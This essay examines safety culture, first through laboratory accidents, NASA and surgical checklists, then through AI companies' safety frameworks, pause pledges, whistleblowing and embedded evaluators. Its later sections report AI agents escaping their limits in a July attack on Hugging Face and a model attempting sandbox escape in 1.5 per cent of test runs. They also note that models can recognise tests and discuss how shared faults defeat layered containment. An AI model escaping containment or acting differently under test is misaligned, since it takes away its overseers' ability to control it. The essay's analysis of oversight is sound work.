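Within 30 days of the fire, a team inspected more than 300 laboratories, storerooms and workshops in UCLA's chemistry department. In eleven laboratories, cabinets for chemicals that react with water stood directly under the emergency showers, and nobody had corrected this in over a decade. Gibson, Schröder and Wayne (2014) add in *A research university's rapid response to a fatal chemistry accident* that the university did not know how many laboratories or researchers it had.

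The university began requiring lead scientists to take a safety class in person, and by mid-2013 all of them had. They also had to record their laboratory's staff, rooms and hazards in an online register at least once a year. Inspectors used a 91-point checklist and could halt work that put someone in immediate danger. They carried out more than four times as many inspections in 2012 as in 2007.

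Researchers resisted at first, partly because the inspectors often did not understand their experiments. When inspectors left, UCLA replaced them with people who had research backgrounds, some with doctorates in chemistry.

In 2010 inspectors began visiting unannounced to see who was wearing protective equipment, and violations fell sharply within a year. Unannounced visits give better evidence than scheduled ones, because people can put on a coat for a visit they expect. But the drop in violations does not show how many injuries the programme prevented. Gibson and colleagues worked for UCLA's safety programme, so they had reason to present it favourably. Their figures also show that a gap remained in 2012, when the register listed 4,326 researchers but 7,356 people took the basic safety course.

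Prosecutors charged both the university and Sangji's supervisor, Patrick Harran, who became the first American professor to face a felony charge over a worker's death. The Los Angeles Times' *UC regents strike plea deal in UCLA chemistry lab death* (2012) reports that the university's governing board accepted responsibility for conditions in the laboratory and promised new safety measures, and that prosecutors dropped the charges against the university. Harran admitted no wrongdoing under his own agreement, which included 800 hours of community service and a $10,000 payment to a burns centre, according to the Center for Progressive Reform.

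The charges came three years after the fire, so they can't have caused the reforms of 2009, but they did spread those reforms to other places. The Daily Bruin (2012) reported that the university created a post to help all ten of its campuses meet the terms of the settlement. Neal Langerman, a safety consultant quoted in Scientific American's *In the wake of the Harran plea deal*, thought the case had caught the attention of "virtually every research chemist". A professor who fears prosecution may check her students' lab coats more carefully, but she may also be slower to report a near miss.

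### An unwritten limit at Texas Tech

On 7 January 2010 a doctoral student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye when an explosive compound detonated. He and a junior colleague had made about 10 grams of it, a hundred times the 100-milligram limit his supervisors had set. The supervisors had told only some of the students about the limit, expecting them to pass it on, and none of the students investigators interviewed knew of a strict limit.

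They had a sensible scientific reason, since their tests needed more material than one small batch could supply and they worried that separate batches would differ. They had also found that small amounts did not explode on impact when wet, and assumed that large amounts would not either. The student wore goggles while breaking up clumps in the powder, took the goggles off, and then came back to stir the powder once more.

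The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* traces the 2010 accident to the university's organisation as well as to the student's choices. About three years earlier, somebody in the same research groups had confused units and made 30 grams of another explosive. A supervisor noticed and immediately divided it into smaller amounts. The student who later lost his fingers saw this happen. The groups told nobody outside, and some newer members first heard of it after the explosion.

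Safety staff regularly found violations in the chemistry laboratories and told the lead scientist and the head of department, often without result. The staff could not close a laboratory, and the vice president they reported to, who was responsible for administration and finance, had no authority over professors. Some professors felt that inspectors were "building a case" against them.

After the explosion, Texas Tech had the safety director report to the vice president for research, who controlled internal research money. Laboratories in the same programme stopped work on explosives, for about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten elsewhere. An expert board recommended a limit of 500 milligrams of explosive, an amount the US Navy thought could injure someone but not permanently, and the Texas Tech professors chose a limit of 50 milligrams. The Department of Homeland Security, which paid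 for the research, began to require a safety plan from the universities it funded through its research centres.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also asked the university to create a reporting system for accidents and near misses, with one person responsible for making sure people acted on the reports. The board asked the American Chemical Society to write guidance on finding hazards in research laboratories, which the society published in 2013, according to a timeline from APLU, an association of American public universities.

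### What happened to chemistry afterwards

In addition to better training, the National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014) recommended that universities consider how well professors promote safety when deciding on tenure, promotion and pay. It also recommended that researchers write a hazard analysis in their notebooks before each experiment, and proposed a national system for reporting accidents and near misses anonymously and without punishment. Students' careers depend on their lead scientist, so they may hesitate to tell her that an experiment looks dangerous.

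The council was too optimistic when it concluded that a university with safety as its core value would never sacrifice safety for research productivity, because every laboratory that makes explosives accepts some danger for the sake of results. The council's more useful advice was to choose research that a department has the staff and equipment to do safely.

It is not clear whether injuries fell. In a 2012 survey of almost 2,400 scientists, reported by *Nature*, 86 per cent thought their laboratories were safe, although nearly half had been injured at work. *A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) concluded that nobody had gathered the data needed to track changes in attitudes and behaviour. Serious accidents continued, including a 2016 explosion at the University of Hawaii in which a postdoctoral researcher lost an arm.

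Even good accident records from one university would be only weak evidence that its reforms worked. If a university averages one very serious accident every ten years, it has a 61 per cent chance of going five years without one even if it changes nothing. Reforms that halved the accident rate would raise that chance only to 78 per cent.

### NASA after Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had struck its left wing during launch. Engineers had asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did. It found that engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA's usual rule was to prove that it was safe.

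The board also objected that the shuttle programme, which had a schedule to keep, could exempt itself from technical requirements. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded from outside the programme, to set those requirements and decide on every exception. NASA created such an authority and later reorganised it around the engineering departments of its field centres. It also set up an engineering and safety centre to investigate technical concerns independently, and created a formal procedure for dissenters to appeal to higher managers.

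Later events give a mixed picture. In 2005, seven members of the panel that checked NASA's preparations to resume shuttle flights complained that NASA's leaders had often failed to set the proper tone or hold people accountable. The next year, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for launching the shuttle Discovery because they were still worried about foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery's safe return does not prove that Griffin was right, but this time the people who decided had heard the objection and planned for it.

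NASA's old habits had returned by July 2013, when water filled astronaut Luca Parmitano's helmet during a spacewalk and could have drowned him. Water had appeared in the same helmet a week earlier, and the team had blamed a leaking drink bag. NASA's investigators found that staff had come to accept small amounts of water in helmets as normal. In 2024, by contrast, after thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule malfunctioned, NASA brought the capsule home empty and left its two astronauts on the space station for months. Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, cited the lost shuttles when he explained the decision.

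Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger launch, also compared NASA with American air traffic control. According to *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey 2009), a review of research on safety and culture, she found that air traffic staff, unlike NASA's, openly discussed even the smallest mishaps, and that this made them more alert to trouble. Controllers can practise this every day because small deviations are frequent, but an organisation that launches a few times a year has to work harder to keep the habit.

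### The surgical checklist

The evidence from hospitals is closer to an experiment. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items and takes a few minutes. The surgical team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. They introduce themselves, confirm the patient's identity and the operation, discuss what might go wrong and count the instruments.

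*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. It compared about 3,700 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist with nearly 4,000 afterwards, and found that deaths fell by almost half. Many health systems then adopted the checklist. From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it, but *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found almost no change in deaths across more than 200,000 operations.

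| Study | Comparison | Complications | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, 2009 | Eight hospitals, before and after | 11.0% to 7.0% | 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues, 2014 | 101 Ontario hospitals, before and after | 3.86% to 3.82% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Haugen and colleagues, 2015 | Two Norwegian hospitals, units started in random order | 19.9% to 11.5% | 1.6% to 1.0% |

The studies counted complications differently, so only the changes within each row are comparable. The falls in deaths in Ontario and Norway could be due to chance.

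One explanation is that many Ontario teams ticked the boxes without carrying out the checks. The hospitals in the first study had volunteered, and local leaders trained their staff. Ontario's figures, which showed nearly perfect use, came from the hospitals themselves. When Pickering and colleagues (2013) watched 294 operations in England, teams attempted the pause before the first cut in 87 per cent of them, but passed on all the required information in only about half of those pauses. They attempted the final check in 9 per cent of operations.

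Ontario's patients were also less likely to die to begin with than those in the 2009 study, and its hospitals probably did many of the things on the checklist before anyone required it. In the 2009 study, most of the fall in deaths came from the four hospitals in poorer settings. At the four richer ones, deaths fell from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, which could have been chance.

Finally, the first study may have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements during the same months would have looked like effects of the checklist, and staff who knew that researchers were watching may have taken more care. Haugen and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by introducing the checklist to surgical units in random order and using the units still waiting for it as the comparison. Complications fell substantially, so the checklist can work in a rich country when staff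 use it.

Ontario's checklist may still have reduced deaths, since the data are consistent with anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise. If the measured difference were real, it would mean about 64 fewer deaths in the 106,000 operations that followed adoption. The study does rule out a halving of deaths like the one that had persuaded governments to act.

### Measuring a safety culture

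The cheapest way to measure safety culture is a questionnaire that asks staff whether, for example, managers listen when someone reports a danger. Researchers often call the result "safety climate", meaning how people see safety at their workplace at the time. Scores tend to be worse where there are more accidents. But Beus and colleagues (2010) combined many studies and found that past injuries predicted an organisation's scores better than the scores predicted later injuries. A poor score may therefore partly reflect staff remembering an earlier accident.

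Visits let outsiders see what people do, though staff can tidy up if they get a day's notice. Interviews can help, especially if inspectors speak to junior staff without their supervisor present. At Texas Tech, a visitor would probably have learned more by asking three students what the limit on explosives was than by checking whether the department had a safety manual.

Reports of accidents and near misses are harder to interpret. Suppose a laboratory has 200 near misses a year and staff report 10 of them, or 5 per cent. After a reform, there are 150 near misses and staff report 60, or 40 per cent. Reports have risen sixfold even though near misses have fallen by a quarter. A manager whose bonus depended on keeping reports low would have reason to stop the reform.

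A team can report more mistakes because its members are more open about them. Amy Edmondson (1996) found evidence of this in hospitals. She expected better-led nursing teams to make fewer mistakes with drugs, but their recorded error rates were higher. A researcher who did not know these results then observed the teams and found that nurses in the units with more recorded errors talked about mistakes more openly. More reports can also mean more mistakes. To tell the difference, an organisation can compare reports with harms that are difficult to hide, such as hospital admissions, or have outsiders check a random sample of its work.

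A good record on small accidents can also mislead. The oil company BP judged safety at its American refineries largely by how often individual workers were injured in accidents such as slips and falls, and that rate was declining. In March 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. According to Silbey, the inquiry found that BP had mistaken the declining injury rate for evidence that the refineries' equipment and processes were safe. An AI company could make the same mistake if it counted offensive chatbot answers and assumed that a lower number meant its agents were under control.

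### Can anyone install a culture?

Silbey doubts that managers can install a safety culture as they would an alarm system. She sees culture as a shared system of meanings that people act within and continually remake, rather than a separate cause that someone can adjust. When managers announce a programme, staff interpret it based on what they already know about the organisation. A nurse who has seen a surgeon humiliate a colleague for speaking up may complete every item on a safety checklist but still stay silent about a problem.

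Silbey's main complaint is that talk of safety culture ignores power. Programmes often try to improve the attitudes of junior workers, who have the least control over budgets, staffing and deadlines. BP named worker fatigue as a cause of the Texas City explosion, but the inquiry pointed out that managers had relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more people. She compares this with seventeenth-century demonstrations at the Royal Society in London, where gentlemen scientists blamed their assistants when an air pump exploded.

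She also criticises research on "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and nuclear plants, which seem to operate dangerous technology with few accidents. When an organisation with all the recommended features had an accident anyway, researchers blamed poor management or changed the criteria. Because any failure can be explained this way, the theory gives managers little guidance.

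Her objection is stronger against broad promises to "change the culture" than against a particular practice, because researchers can test a practice without agreeing on what culture is. The Norwegian trial, for example, tested whether a pause before surgery reduces complications. Another reply, from Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2014), is that a more precise concept of culture, taken from sociology and anthropology, could still be useful in research on injuries.

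The chemistry cases support her point about power, since several of the changes gave somebody new authority. Inspectors at UCLA could stop dangerous work, the safety director at Texas Tech answered to someone with influence over professors, and a funder could withhold money. None of these changes required anyone to feel differently about safety, although people may take inspectors more seriously when inspectors have the power to close laboratories.

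### Harms that have never occurred

Chemists already knew that tert-butyllithium burns, and surgeons could test a checklist by counting complications, which are common. Permanent loss of control over AI has never happened, so nobody can test a reform by counting cases before and after it.

No weapon has ever produced a nuclear explosion by accident either. Silbey describes how the political scientist Scott Sagan studied that risk by searching declassified archives for near misses. In 1968 an American bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed in Greenland, and the conventional explosives in all four went off and scattered radioactive debris. Planners had listed at least ten ways a shared fault might set off a weapon by accident. None matched what happened, but the bombs' design still prevented a nuclear explosion. The bomber had been flying as a backup to make sure the United States could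 always retaliate, so this precaution created the danger.

The Greenland crash suggests that safeguards should not depend on predicting the exact accident. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) explains how engineers can plan this way. They define a hazard as a system state that would lead to an accident under the worst conditions, then design the system so it never enters that state. For an AI agent, one such state might be holding working passwords for outside systems while nobody is monitoring it. Engineers can forbid this without knowing whether the agent would misuse the passwords, or why.

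Dobbe lists four things that anyone controlling a system needs: a goal that includes safety limits, a way to act on the system, a way to observe it and a model of how it behaves. The Texas Tech professors lacked at least a way to act on the system, because they had not made sure that students knew the limit, and a way to observe it, because they did not know about the 10 grams. AI developers can provide much of the first three, but a model of the system's behaviour is harder because they cannot yet reliably predict what a capable agent will do in a new situation.

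A stricter approach would reverse the burden of proof that Columbia's engineers faced. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that developers of high-risk AI should have to show regulators that the danger is below a set limit. Their model is nuclear power, where designers must show that they expect damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years. They suggest, purely as an illustration, a limit of 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control over AI.

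Testing alone could hardly establish that an AI agent fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 runs. To be 95 per cent confident of that, a company would need about 300,000 independent runs without a failure. The runs would also have to resemble real use, and Wasil and colleagues note that models can sometimes recognise a test. Reactor designers also have few accidents to learn from, but they can calculate the risk from the known failure rates of pumps and valves. AI developers have no comparable figures for the parts of a model. If they had to prove an exact level of risk, they could therefore end up giving a confident number with little evidence to support it. They could still be required to state their evidence and let outsiders challenge it.

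Kroll and colleagues warn against "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", and a checklist for AI developers could easily become one. A company could guard against this by testing its checklist as the Norwegian trial did. Before giving an agent new permissions, a team would pause to confirm what the agent can reach, who is watching it and who can stop it. Teams would adopt the pause in random order, and outsiders would count how often agents exceeded their permissions in teams with and without the pause. Such breaches are probably frequent enough to measure, but they might be a poor guide to catastrophe, as slips and falls were at BP. The outsiders should therefore also record how far each breach could have spread if nobody had stopped it.

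## What have AI companies done to build a safety culture?

AI companies have relied mostly on written rules to build a safety culture. Their main tool is the frontier safety framework, a company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Companies have also adopted policies on raising concerns and, since September 2026, have begun letting outside evaluators work alongside their staff.

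### Turning a distant risk into a task

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Six others had promised a framework there but had not produced one. A good framework, in their view, lets a company decide in advance what it will do if a model becomes dangerous in a particular way. It needs four things:

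1. A capability threshold. One of Meta's is a model that can break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help.
2. A test of whether a model has reached the threshold. Staff should give the model the tools and prompting tricks that a real attacker would use.
3. A required safeguard, such as better protection against theft of the model, or filters that block dangerous requests.
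4. Somebody who decides. At OpenAI, staff report on the model's capabilities and safeguards, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. The board can overrule them.

An engineer can do her part of this without having an opinion about whether AI could cause extinction. She runs the test because the company has scheduled it and can't release the model until she has finished. The engineer who kept postponing her safety work needed her manager to schedule and require it in much the same way.

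Because companies test only at intervals, a threshold also needs a safety margin. Suppose a company tests every six months, and the length of the tasks its models can complete doubles every four months. If a model falls just below the threshold at one test, its successor at the next test could handle tasks 2.8 times as long (2^(6/4)). The company should therefore act at about a third of the task length it considers dangerous. Testing every three months, as Naver promises, would reduce the growth between tests to a factor of 1.7.

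Test results changed at least one major release in 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers, and could write working attacks on them without human guidance. Anthropic judged it too dangerous to release without tight restrictions, and in June publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. Within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds. Officials may simply have wanted to keep the technology from other countries, so the order doesn't prove that the safeguards were weak. The institute doesn't identify a written threshold that obliged Anthropic to hold Mythos back, so the company might have restricted the model even without a safety framework.

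A company can also respond to an awkward result by changing the rule. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework set specific limits on capabilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those limits on cybersecurity tests. The final framework, published in August, left the limits out.

### The promise to pause

The hardest case for any framework is a model that reaches a threshold before the company has an adequate safeguard. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. According to Semafor's report that month, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

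Anthropic published its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with xAI and Google DeepMind, which had changed their frameworks without explanation. The condition about competitors continued an argument from the previous version of Anthropic's framework. Anthropic had written that it might lower its safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

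This is the race argument again, and it is somewhat persuasive. But a promise to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep, and when one company abandons its promise, its rivals have less reason to keep theirs.

Judging risk relative to competitors can also make the whole industry more dangerous in small steps. Google DeepMind's framework now lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors have already released. If five companies in turn each release a model 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one on the market, each can call its own addition small, but the riskiest model will be 61 per cent riskier than before (1.1^5).

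The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have said they could support a joint pause, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None has offered to stop first or defined what would start or end the pause.

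OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026 while its competitors continued. These pauses are better evidence of changed behaviour than any pledge, but both came after its agents had escaped their limits. A safety threshold should stop the work before that happens.

### What outside ratings measure

Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Anthropic scored 26, 21, 41 and 49 per cent in these areas. Its average of 34 per cent was the highest of the twelve, and the median company scored 18 per cent.

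The criteria, which the researchers call aspirational, come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation that have had decades to develop their methods. Companies could still score higher than they do. One that copied the best existing rule for every criterion would score 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent for governance.

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or lower on risk culture, meaning how staff deal with risk in their daily work. NVIDIA did best, with 75 per cent, for promising regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. xAI got 50 per cent, partly for writing that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Anthropic also got 50 per cent, for compulsory training in information security, which may prevent thefts but wouldn't lead staff to think more carefully about loss of control.

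These scores, like the nearly perfect records from Ontario's hospitals, describe what is on paper rather than what people do. A company with a short framework would score badly even if its habits were excellent, and a detailed framework would earn a high score even if the company ignored it. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the report on its test results that its framework had promised.

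The Future of Life Institute used a wider range of evidence, including test results, research and incidents. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The table shows the five companies with the most capable models, out of the companies that both organisations rated.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues: overall | Governance | Future of Life Institute: overall | Governance |
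|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C− |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | F |

xAI shows how much the method matters. It scored above most companies for risk culture in its framework, yet the institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

The institute has called for a pause in AI development, so it is not a neutral judge. Its panel included Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who have both warned of catastrophe. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a grade partly reflects agreement with a particular outlook. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

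Companies have done least about the most extreme risks, according to both ratings, which used different methods. Stelling and colleagues gave companies a median score of 6 per cent for safeguards against loss of control, because the companies mostly described research they hoped to do. The institute's panel gave no company more than a D+ for existential safety.

Governments have begun to give these documents legal force. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must supply a framework to its AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own rules. For a company that earns billions, the publicity would probably matter more than the fine. The law could also encourage vague commitments, because a company that says only that it "may notify the authorities"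 can hardly violate that rule. xAI made this kind of change in August 2025, before the law existed, when it replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with "may notify".

### Does trial and error guarantee failures?

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current framework and later resigned over the company's culture. In October 2026 he wrote in The Atlantic that the problem went deeper than rules. OpenAI relies on what it calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. Robinson argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes him, and that "the time for trial and error is over".

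Mowshowitz quotes someone who had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and had never knowingly met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes a company spokesperson's reply that OpenAI made sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The pauses support the claim about slowing down, but the claim that OpenAI kept its models' capabilities within what it could safely manage is difficult to accept after the July attack.

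The reply also doesn't address Robinson's main point. He was asking for barriers that would have contained the failure, whereas pausing afterward is part of trial and error. His diagnosis is slightly wrong too. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, before any public release, so more cautious deployment alone would not have prevented it.

Adding a second safety barrier can greatly reduce the risk that an AI model escapes, but it helps less if one fault can disable both barriers. According to Asianet Newsable, Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape from a sandbox in 1.5 per cent of test runs. As a rough calculation, if one barrier stopped 99 per cent of such attempts, the model would escape in about one run in 6,700. A second barrier of the same quality, with unrelated faults, would cut this to one in 670,000. But if a tenth of the first barrier's failures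 came from something that disables both, such as a wrong network setting, the rate would be about one in 61,000, eleven times higher than with unrelated faults. Engineers from other industries know how to look for such shared faults, but they can't yet say how a more capable model would attack the barriers.

Some OpenAI employees disagreed about Robinson's essay. Joshua Achiam called its central criticism "substantial and correct", adding that practices good enough a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. Another employee, who posts as roon, defended iterative deployment as "a massive success". He argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned this through iterative deployment.

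Releasing a product can reveal faults that nobody could have found otherwise. Miles Brundage, who regrets having helped to popularise this idea, distinguished such releases from those with faults the company already knows about, which only get the product to customers sooner. OpenAI could show which it had been doing by publishing, after each incident, whether anyone had reported the fault beforehand.

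California's attorney general has since taken up the criticism of OpenAI's culture. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state sued the company in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". These are one side's allegations, but a trial could reveal internal records that no rating organisation has seen.

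### Can staff speak up?

Someone who notices a fault early needs a safe way to report it. Anthropic has some of the best protections on paper. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, it promised to let staff report breaches anonymously to the executive responsible for the framework, and to set up a way to take complaints about that executive to the board. It also promised to protect staff who report from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped to write, each scored 90 per cent for their whistleblower protections. Microsoft and xAI scored 75 per cent. OpenAI scored 25 per cent because it had a whistleblowing policy but did not commit in its framework to preventing retaliation.

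Stelling and colleagues add that eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or lower. This can't be right, because five companies scored higher, which leaves at most seven.

A whistleblowing policy is useful only if staff trust it. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta reasonable marks for the quality of its policy but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee deciding whether to report something will probably pay more attention to how the company treated the last person who did than to the written policy.

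The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is running an anonymous survey of staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It asks what stops them from speaking up and how their employers evaluate concerns. AIWI was still collecting answers in June 2026 and has promised a report. It does not plan to compare companies, so the results won't show whether staff at Anthropic feel safer speaking up than staff at OpenAI. The most frightened employees may also avoid the survey, even though it is anonymous.

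OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October. Eight days later they published a letter to the company's board and safety committees. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety above the company's short-term interests, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*.

The researchers denied leaking details of OpenAI's latest model designs, which are said to make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling* also gives Wang's account of her firing. OpenAI told her the reason was her access to an executive's email, which she said the company had granted for recruitment. She said she asked the IT department to remove the access when she finished, then accidentally opened a confidential message on her phone and told the executive shortly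 afterwards.

OpenAI's research leaders answered within hours, saying an investigation had found a breach that went beyond what the letter described. They again denied punishing anyone for raising concerns and said they would "continue to be extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Financial Express quoted their statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

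If Wang's account is complete, her dismissal is hard to reconcile with that last promise. OpenAI says her account is incomplete but has not published the evidence. The board's safety committee could examine that evidence and report whether the punishment was in line with previous cases, without revealing secrets.

Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC story reposted by Formosa Deportiva. He and Korbak thought they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. This mattered more because OpenAI had just promised to bring such evaluators into the company.

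### Evaluators inside the companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack in July, because it arose much earlier in the model's development. Risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which evaluators cannot learn by testing a model alone. Apollo now has a contract to do embedded evaluation, so it benefits from this argument, but the July attack does support it.

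On 12 September Dario Amodei promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Sam Altman promised to do the same. Six days later more than 100 researchers and other specialists signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full control over what they publish, no other significant business with the companies they assess, and no payment that depends on their findings.

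The companies have met these conditions unevenly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team this kind of access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers and office space, and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the missing text. This is an advance, because none of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed had promised to let outsiders publish without interference.

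METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of Anthropic's models. The last exclusion may prove important, because a model's design can affect whether anyone can follow its reasoning.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs approval before publishing. The consultancy Accenture is a more awkward choice because it helps businesses adopt AI and so benefits when they trust the technology. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund evaluators independently.

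OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their case to end outside assessment, but this has not happened so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Each organisation gets only what OpenAI thinks its assessment needs. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked more like contract work.

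Under Apollo's terms, six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

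That rule keeps rumours out of the report but makes it harder for Apollo to use what a worried employee says in private. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. After the October dismissals, an OpenAI engineer may want to know whether anyone will record that she spoke to an evaluator.

Some evidence suggests that outside review can change what a company does. After METR and Redwood's pilot review, OpenAI said it had repaired some of the weaknesses they found. The new arrangements have not yet produced similar evidence. Each company still chooses its evaluators and could decline to renew an agreement with a critical one. To show that it listens to its evaluators, a company could publish, with each evaluation, a list of the training runs and releases it delayed, changed or cancelled because of the findings.
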